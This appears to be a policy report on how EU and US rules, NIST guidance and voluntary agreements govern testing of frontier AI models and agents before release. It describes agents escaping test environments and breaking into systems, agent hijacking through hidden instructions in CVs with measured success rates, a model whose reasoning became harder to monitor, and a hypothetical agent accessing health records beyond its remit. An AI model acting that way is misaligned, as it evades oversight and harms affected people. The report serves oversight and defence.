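Developers have reason to limit access because an evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards or use output probabilities to work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, limiting how long accounts stay active, and testing on site. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. They had found no case of outsiders getting the model access in AL3 for a closed frontier model, so its security risks are harder to judge.

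### Access after release

Measure 3.5 covers a different stage from Appendix 3.5. It requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model that is already on the market. The Code specifies access to the most capable released version, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought of both where available. Signatories must also publish their criteria for assessing evaluators' applications.

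Evaluators have more freedom to publish at this stage. The developer must not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. For example, they must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

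This access could reveal faults that a hurried test before release missed, but customers would already be exposed to them. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here, so a developer that uses it for a particular risk can avoid both the outside test before release and the duty to give evaluators access afterwards.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission exercises its powers over general-purpose models through the AI Office and can begin by requesting information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request can cover documents and anything else needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. In the example, the AI Office could ask why the developer stopped testing after 40 networks and how many scaffolds it had tried. The Model Report does not have to state either explicitly.

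Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting the AI Board. It can do this when the information it has received is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab48. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The AI Office could then run the network test with its own scaffold and compare the result with the developer's 30%.

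Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before using these powers, it may discuss the problem with the developer and make the developer's commitments binding.

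Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a required measure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

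None of these articles requires the developer to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The developer decides whether to release it, but the Commission may later disagree.

A signatory faces that risk too, because the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Martino Lena nonetheless describes the Code as creating a presumption of compliance.

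### Agents built by the model's own developer

The AI Office also supervises systems built by the model's developer or another company in the same group, such as a hiring agent sold by the frontier developer. Mondaq distinguishes two kinds of information request for such systems. The provider does not have to answer a simple request, but can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the request is made by formal decision, the provider can also be fined for an incomplete answer.

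The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, published in November 2025, went further and included testing before release. The Commission, or a notified body acting on its behalf, would assess and test high-risk systems of this kind that need a third-party conformity assessment. This would cover few agents. Even the frontier developer's own hiring agent would be excluded, because recruitment systems go through self-assessment. The proposal covered finished systems and would not have created an approval procedure for the models inside them.

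### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office first used its powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another, on copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers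 and for companies that build on models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Reports differ on when the Commission began asking about agents that had escaped from tests. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In the quoted remarks, however, Virkkunen mentioned security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were also the subjects of the August requests. She later told ECO that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November.

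Virkkunen said the new questions asked how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. She acknowledged that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, although the companies had been reporting incidents. In her view, the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Officials cannot request records of an escape that the developer has not noticed. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs.

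The next step may be a formal investigation. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The same people said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would raise the disputed question of how far the Act's exemption for testing extends. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates those replies to 24 November and says the Commission has imposed no penalty.

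### How much the AI Office can check

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Suppose, as an invented example, that ten developers each release four models a year, and a team of four spends 20 business days testing each model for one risk. The testing would take 3,200 person-days a year, and 36 people can work about 7,900. Testing every model for all four specified risks would take 12,800 person-days, more than the whole unit could work even if no one spent time reading Model Reports.

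The AI Office will have to rely on developers and the evaluators they choose for most results, even though it can hire experts and does not need to test every model. It will have to save its own tests for cases that already look suspicious.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams could watch tests as they happen and see runs that the Model Report omits. The proposal would require many more staff, and either the developers' consent or a clear legal basis for entering a laboratory before a model is on the market. The teams could only object to a release unless they had the power to delay it.

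Martino Lena argues that access alone would not reveal which of a developer's decisions are value judgements rather than technical findings. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than missing a dangerous one.

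The same choice could change the result for the example model. Suppose it breaks into 12 of the 40 networks, refuses to attack 6 and fails on the rest. If refusals count as failures, its score is 30% and it stays below the 40% threshold. If they count as successes, its score is 45% and it needs stronger safeguards.

Better access would resolve much of this disagreement, because evaluators with a version of the model that does not refuse could run the six remaining attacks and count the successes. Martino Lena's argument is stronger in her second example, in which OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). An evaluator could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but the measurement would not settle how much loss of monitorability is acceptable. That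 loss would also make the chain of thought less useful to evaluators.

Her proposed taxonomy would have each developer record such decisions, and the reasons for them, at the same stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. The AI Office could then see that one developer counted refusals as successes and another as failures, and ask the second to justify its lower score.

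## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks before deployment

No general federal law requires a conformity assessment if the firm sells its hiring agent to employers in the United States. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) addresses many of the same topics as the EU's high-risk requirements, but it is voluntary. It sets out outcomes that an organisation should reach, such as a documented decision on whether to release a system. It contains no pass marks, and NIST does not certify products or companies that follow it. A firm can therefore claim to follow the framework without showing anyone its test results.

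### The four functions

NIST groups the outcomes into four functions:

- *Govern* covers the organisation's policies, training and lines of responsibility.
- *Map* covers what a system is for, where people will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- *Measure* covers testing and monitoring those risks.
- *Manage* covers the response to them, including whether to release the system at all.

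The functions contain 72 subcategories, with labels such as MEASURE 2.3. NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first and then start on Map, but they can use any order and leave subcategories out. NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". A firm that has worked through a dozen subcategories can therefore say it follows the AI RMF, as can one that has worked through all 72.

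The NIST AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation, and report how uncertain the results are.

The framework does not prescribe a *risk tolerance*, which is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. An organisation should first follow existing laws and industry rules, and where there are none, define a reasonable tolerance itself. The EU's high-risk rules leave a provider similar freedom, but under them an authority can challenge the provider's choice, which NIST has no power to do.

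In some cases, such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or there is catastrophic risk, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks. Few faults in a hiring agent would be that serious, so the developer would mostly rely on its own risk tolerance.

An organisation can adapt the framework to its work by writing a *profile*, and NIST gives a hiring profile as an example. The firm would describe its current practice and its target, then plan how to close the gap. For example, it may have tested the agent with one employer's software but want results from five before release. A profile would also show a customer which subcategories the firm had left out.

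### The outcomes that matter for release

Under MAP 3.5, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. For the hiring agent, the evidence would include a list of the actions it can take alone, the actions that need approval, and who approves them. The firm has to assess these processes as well as document them. The test described earlier, in which the firm plants errors in shortlists and counts how many the recruiters catch, would do this.

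MEASURE 2.3 calls for evidence that the system performs well enough, by a standard the firm sets, in conditions similar to deployment. The firm would need results from tests with realistic vacancies, applicant databases and email accounts, and a record of how the test conditions differed from those at a customer's office.

The mix of test cases can matter as much as their realism. Suppose the agent misreads 1% of typed CVs and 6% of scanned ones. If 80% of the test CVs are typed, the overall error rate is 2%, but an employer that receives equal numbers of each would see 3.5%. The firm should report the two rates separately so that each employer can calculate its own overall rate.

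NIST adds that systems meant to replace or support human work need some human baseline, though it acknowledges that one is difficult to establish. Before release, the firm could give recruiters the same applications and record how often they make the same mistakes. Without this comparison, an employer cannot tell whether a 2% error rate would be an improvement on human recruiters.

MEASURE 2.6 requires an organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST defines safety in terms of danger to life, health, property or the environment. A wrongful rejection rarely causes such danger, so the comparison with risk tolerance is the more demanding part for the hiring agent.

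To test safe failure, the firm could disconnect the calendar halfway through a task, or give the agent a CV in a language it handles badly. The evidence would be the share of cases where the agent stopped and called a recruiter instead of guessing. NIST also says safety metrics should reflect real-time monitoring and response times. If the agent sends 40 emails a minute and staff need 15 minutes to notice a fault, 600 applicants could receive a wrong message. A limit of two emails a minute would reduce that to 30.

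MEASURE 2.7 requires only that the organisation evaluate and document security and resilience. Evidence for the hiring agent would include the success rates of attacks through CVs and emails. If a hidden instruction works in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits 25 CVs under different names has about a 40% chance of at least one success. The firm could satisfy MEASURE 2.7 by recording that result, but it would then have to explain under MEASURE 2.6 why the risk is tolerable.

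MANAGE 2.4 also calls for working mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. Stopping the model may not be enough for an agent, because it may have emails waiting to go out and interviews it has booked but not yet announced. The firm could run a drill in which someone revokes the agent's access to email, cancels the queued messages and hands its unfinished tasks to recruiters. Useful evidence would include how long this took, which tasks went missing and who was on call.

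With these results, the firm can determine, as MANAGE 1.1 asks, whether the agent achieves its intended purpose and whether deployment should proceed. A dated memo could record the test results, the firm's risk tolerance, the remaining risks, any staff objections and the reasons for the decision. An executive should sign the memo because, under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about these risks.

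The firm cannot measure every risk, because it did not build the underlying model. NIST warns that a supplier may use different risk metrics from its customer or not disclose them. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The hiring firm could record that it relies on the model developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, so an employer would at least know which claims the firm had not checked.

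### Who has to do the assessment

MEASURE 1.3, the main provision on independence, calls for regular assessments to involve in-house experts who were not the system's front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. An organisation can therefore assess its own system without an outside assessor, as the EU allows for most Annex III systems.

Under the rest of the subcategory, organisations should consult domain experts, users, outsiders and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A firm with a high tolerance could decide not to consult rejected applicants, for example.

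In its comments on the first draft, the software industry group BSA appears to quote a provision under which an independent third party or experts other than front-line developers would "ideally" carry out one of the evaluations. That wording listed the third party first but still treated the two as alternatives.

MEASURE 1.3 rules out an assessment in which only the agent's developers take part. If the engineer who wrote the email software also designs its tests, runs them and approves the results, the firm has not met this outcome. In a small firm where every engineer worked on the agent, nobody may have both the expertise and the independence to assess it. That firm would in practice need an outside assessor, though a larger firm would not.

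NIST also describes it as good practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Ideally, the people who verify and validate a system should also be different from those who test and evaluate it. Validation here means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. At the hiring firm, one team might measure how often the agent misreads CVs, and another might decide whether the results show that employers can rely on its shortlists.

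A comparison chart by BSA pairs MEASURE 1.3 with separate layers of internal review, such as splitting risk management between product, compliance and governance teams. This reading fits the text, and it suits BSA's members because it lets them keep the whole assessment inside the company.

NIST asks only that the internal experts or outside assessors be "involved", so a reviewer who spent an hour with the final results would arguably qualify. The firm would have better evidence if the reviewer had approved the thresholds before testing, could run additional tests, and could report directly to the executive who decides whether to release the system.

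*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, treats self-assessments and independent evaluations as important for different reasons. Developers have better access to material about their own systems, and an independent evaluation will often start from the developer's self-assessment. Many commenters told NTIA that developers should assess themselves, ideally using the AI RMF. NIST acknowledges that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but organisations can follow its framework without outside review.

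### Whether NIST has revised the framework

Version 1.0, from January 2023, is still the published framework. In an August 2026 copy of its website, NIST describes a revised version as "in progress". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST also plans a formal review with outside contributors by 2028.

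The Action Plan's changes would probably affect the outcomes on diverse teams more than those on testing. None of the outcomes applied to the hiring agent above mentions the three subjects. The future of MEASURE 2.11, which covers evaluation of fairness and bias, is less certain. Whatever happens to it, laws against employment discrimination would still give the hiring firm a reason to test how its agent treats different groups.

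### What NIST has added for agents

Most of NIST's agent-specific work is still planned or in draft. Some newer documents use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The change does not limit the documents to AI that surpasses humans. CAISI has also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

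| Work | Use before release | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | Suggests ways to manage risks, including through testing | Final, July 2024 |
| Agent hijacking evaluation | Shows how to test agents against hidden instructions | Results published January 2025 |
| Benchmark evaluation guidance, AI 800-2 | Suggests how to run and report automated tests of language models | Draft, January 2026 |
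| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Develops voluntary guidelines and supports industry standards | Under way since February 2026 |
| Security control overlays for agents | Would help organisations select security controls | Planned, with the series to be final in 2027 |
| Practices for incidents in training and evaluation | Suggest how to contain agents that exceed their instructions | Published October 2026 |
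| Taxonomy of attacks on AI | Gives testers common terms for attacks and defences | Draft, comments until 18 December 2026 |
| Guidance on evaluating uplift | Will suggest how to measure the extra ability people gain from AI | Draft, November 2026 |

The main finished addition to the AI RMF is the Generative AI Profile, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* dates to 26 July 2024. It identifies risks that are particular to generative AI or made worse by it, and suggests actions under the four functions. It also cautions that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to actual use. For example, a model's score on a professional exam does not show that it can do the job. Similarly, the hiring agent might send a rejection to the wrong person even if its underlying model does very well on a test of employment law.

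NIST's work on *agent hijacking* is closer to a practical test. An agent is hijacked when it reads data that contains malicious instructions and follows them, as the hiring agent might with a doctored CV. In January 2025, CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. If the hiring firm tested only existing attacks, it could seriously underestimate how vulnerable its agent is.

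The average success rate also rose, from 57% to 80%, when the testers tried each attack in a set 25 times instead of once. If every attempt had been independent with a 57% chance of success, almost all the attacks would have worked within 25 tries, so some tasks were evidently much harder to hijack than others. The firm should therefore report results for each kind of attack, such as forwarding applicants' data or changing a ranking, as well as an average. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that CAISI also concluded that evaluations must anticipate weaknesses testers do not yet know about.

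In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure agents. According to MeriTalk, it wanted evidence about agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excludes ordinary chatbots. It asked which attacks are unique to agents, which defences work, and how to test and constrain agents in use. The request also covered models that pursue misaligned objectives without having been compromised. A hiring agent that opened health records to improve its rankings could be such a case.

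The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters for testing because an employer needs to know whether the hiring agent or a recruiter sent an email, and what the agent was allowed to do. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the initiative to also cover testing and assurance. At the launch, ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) said NIST would announce guidelines and other deliverables in the following months.

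NIST's planned control overlays would be more specific. An overlay adapts NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* proposes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. As of its October 2026 update, the only draft text was an outline for predictive AI, dated January.

NIST appears to be behind schedule. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), it planned a full draft for predictive AI by June 2026, put agents last in the series, and expected to finish the series in 2027.

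The hiring agent may need controls from two overlays, those for predictive AI and single agents, because it screens CVs and also acts on the results. Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, gives CV screening as an example of predictive AI and autonomous coding assistants as an example of single agents. Neither overlay would show whether the agent's rankings are fair, because the overlays deal with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

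NIST's other recent documents cover narrower problems. NIST (2026) has drafted an agent-focused taxonomy of attacks to inform later standards and guides. The ten incident practices that NIST published with two US security agencies concern agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, these practices include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updates to the agency's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents as future work.

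Testing methods are also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) seeks comments on draft guidance that is more relevant to the frontier developer than to the hiring firm. A test of uplift might compare how well novices plan a cyberattack with and without the developer's model. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST launched a programme for grading models in July 2026. NIST keeps the test data private, which makes it harder for a developer to raise its score by training on the answers.

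In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, explained part of the delay by saying that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems. For now, the hiring firm can take ideas from NIST's drafts and experiments, but it has to write its own test procedure.

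### How voluntary guidance gains legal effect

A federal agency that used the hiring agent to select staff would have binding duties. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used in hiring is high-impact.

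Under the memorandum, an agency must complete an impact assessment for a high-impact system and test the system before using it. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. If the agency cannot inspect the vendor's model, it can send test cases to the system and observe the results. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in limited circumstances.

The memorandum binds the agency and does not make the AI RMF compulsory. But a vendor that has gathered evidence for MEASURE 2.3 will find it easier to answer the agency's questions. The agency can also require that evidence in the contract.

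A private employer can also require a vendor by contract to follow the AI RMF, and failing to do so may then be a breach. A clause that requires only that "the vendor shall follow the AI RMF" would be difficult to enforce, because the framework lets organisations select subcategories and set their own risk tolerance. A better clause would name MEASURE 2.3 and 2.7, specify the tests, set binding maximum failure rates, and entitle the employer to see the results.

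NIST guidance can also influence regulators and courts that have no duty to apply it. Pillsbury says that NIST's frameworks often shape supervisory expectations and procurement standards, especially in regulated industries. Crowell & Moring says in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use that separate draft as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. If the hiring agent leaked applicants' records, a plaintiff might ask why the firm had skipped a test that NIST recommends.

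In banking, supervisors can turn similar expectations into questions for a company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI and agents. Its components include testing, human control, supplier risks and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). A bank that bought an agent might therefore need evidence from the vendor, even though the examiner supervises the bank.

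Some states have written NIST's work into law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, including intentional unlawful discrimination. The Act gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Discovering the violation through testing, including red-teaming, can also support a defence.

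Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a comparable defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF or a similar framework. The legislature postponed the Act before it took effect, so a company would need to check the current law before relying on that defence.

These defences require courts to decide what it means to comply with guidance that NIST wrote as voluntary outcomes and suggestions. No NIST certificate exists, so the company would have to rely on its own records, such as its profile, the thresholds it set before testing, the reviewer's comments and the signed release decision. In Texas, the required version could also change without a new vote by the legislature, because the law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile.

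## Government testing of frontier models in the United States

The AI RMF gives the US government no right to see the frontier developer's model before release. The government gets access through voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI, NIST's testing body. Since August 2026 it has had a second voluntary arrangement, led by security agencies. Officials have also used export controls and private requests to influence who can use new models. None of this applies to the hiring agent, because the government is testing general-purpose models for national security risks.

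### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after public release and carries out related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI can test in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

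CAISI can therefore see more than the EU's AI Office normally does before a release. The AI Office receives a Model Report, whereas CAISI could attack the 40 simulated company networks itself, using a version of the model that does not refuse. But the developer has to agree to the testing, and NIST does not mention any power to delay a release. It says the results support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

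Outsiders learn little about the tests. NIST's announcement does not include the names of the models in the 40 evaluations, how long testers had with them, or a commitment that CAISI will publish its findings. CAISI has published some results, including those from the hijacking tests described earlier and from joint tests with the UK's AISI. A customer who knows only that a developer has an agreement cannot tell whether CAISI tested a particular model, what it found, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

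### The order of 2 June 2026

The second arrangement comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, in consultation with other officials.
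2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that this section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that skips the whole procedure does not violate the order.

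Under the text, the government's access can begin up to 30 days before the model's release to trusted partners. If a frontier developer planned to release its model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public's. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes the access period as up to 30 days before public release.

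The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone designing a biological weapon. CAISI could still test such a model under a separate agreement. The order does not mention CAISI, and the agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the procedure.

Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders also cannot tell how well it tests a model as an agent. The NSA might use a better scaffold than the developer's, or a test that gives the model no tools. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its model's result but not how close the model came to the threshold.

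### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House said in August that the voluntary framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies that attended a meeting there on 4 August agreed to the framework, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they could not scan or photograph the document, and that some now rely on memory for its terms. It adds that the final version has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused such an incident.

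The framework also leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that developers can submit closed models for review, but nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. The government therefore reviews models that developers can still withdraw or patch, while anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it regardless of what later tests find.

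*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the government should state which kinds of capability make a model covered, what evidence it needs, and how the NSA's director decides. The distinction is reasonable, because a developer would gain little from knowing only that the test covers, for example, attacks on power grids.

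### Whether the government approves releases in practice

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer in early December, says that a proposed licensing law would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The claim appears to contradict the June order. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House also denied conducting oversight of AI models. The two best-documented cases, both from June 2026, support part of Transformer's claim.

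In the first case, on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says this happened three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and gives a disputed security flaw, a jailbreak, as one of the reasons. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says it forced Anthropic to remove the models from public access altogether. The government acted when Fable 5 was already on sale, rather than refusing permission in advance, but it showed that it could use an existing power to stop a release it objected to.

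Two weeks later, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of partners, and that it had told the government about their participation. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, describes these partners as vetted by the government and quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

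*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two unnamed people who said that the government now decided which companies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not grant approval for private companies' releases. The order does allow officials to help choose early users, so the dispute is mainly over whether developers can overrule them.

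The current approach is not licensing in the legal sense. A licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without approval, whereas a developer that refused a request like the one OpenAI received would not violate the June order. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a new law or existing statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried.

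But the White House's description is also incomplete. OpenAI limited its launch despite its stated objections, two weeks after the government restricted a competitor's models. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, calls the programme "voluntary" in name only. A leading developer would at least find a request hard to refuse, because officials could respond with export controls or other powers. Transformer's comparison therefore fairly describes the pressure on developers, but it is too strong if it means that every advanced model now needs approval. The documented cases predate the finished framework, and its terms are secret.

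An informal system is worse for developers than a licensing law in one respect, because a law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria, deadline or appeal process. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could favour political allies when choosing who gets early access. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

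### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among the signatories. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

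- internal controls that track a model's behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that verifies these controls and fixes problems;
- outside auditors who assess whether the controls and detection systems work; and
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It has no formal enforcement mechanism.

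The dates were set later. On 3 December, officials met the signatories, and the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by that day. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. Hashim and colleagues describe 31 December as a deadline set by the White House task force, but the companies only promised to meet it and are not legally required to.

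A company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, well before any audit is complete. The audit also covers less than a full evaluation of the model. At the frontier developer, an auditor might release a test agent in a closed network and check whether the monitoring system detects the agent's attempt to leave. This would be useful evidence about the safeguards but would not establish whether the model can break into half of the 40 networks. According to Baker Botts' summary, the reports go to the board committee, and no release has to wait for them.

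Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in an October interview that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If counted from the task force's creation on 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027.

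### Proposals in Congress

Four proposals would replace voluntary testing with legal duties. None of them was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Who would test | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval a developer would need for each advanced model |
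| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Independent verification organisations | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, introduced 10 November 2026 | The NSA | The government, generally until the developer implements the NSA's recommendations |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It would require tests before internal use as well as before release, so it could cover a coding agent that only the developer's staff use. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the law passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Like Hungary's proposal for the EU, the bill would also require many more government evaluators.

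The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Its original July 2026 version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The American AI Security Act differs from the MONITOR Act in what happens if the government is slow to review a model. As MeriTalk describes the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more, and the developer could deploy the model if the government missed the deadline. Under the MONITOR Act, a model could not be released without approval. Allowing deployment after a missed deadline protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model that the agency had not finished reviewing.

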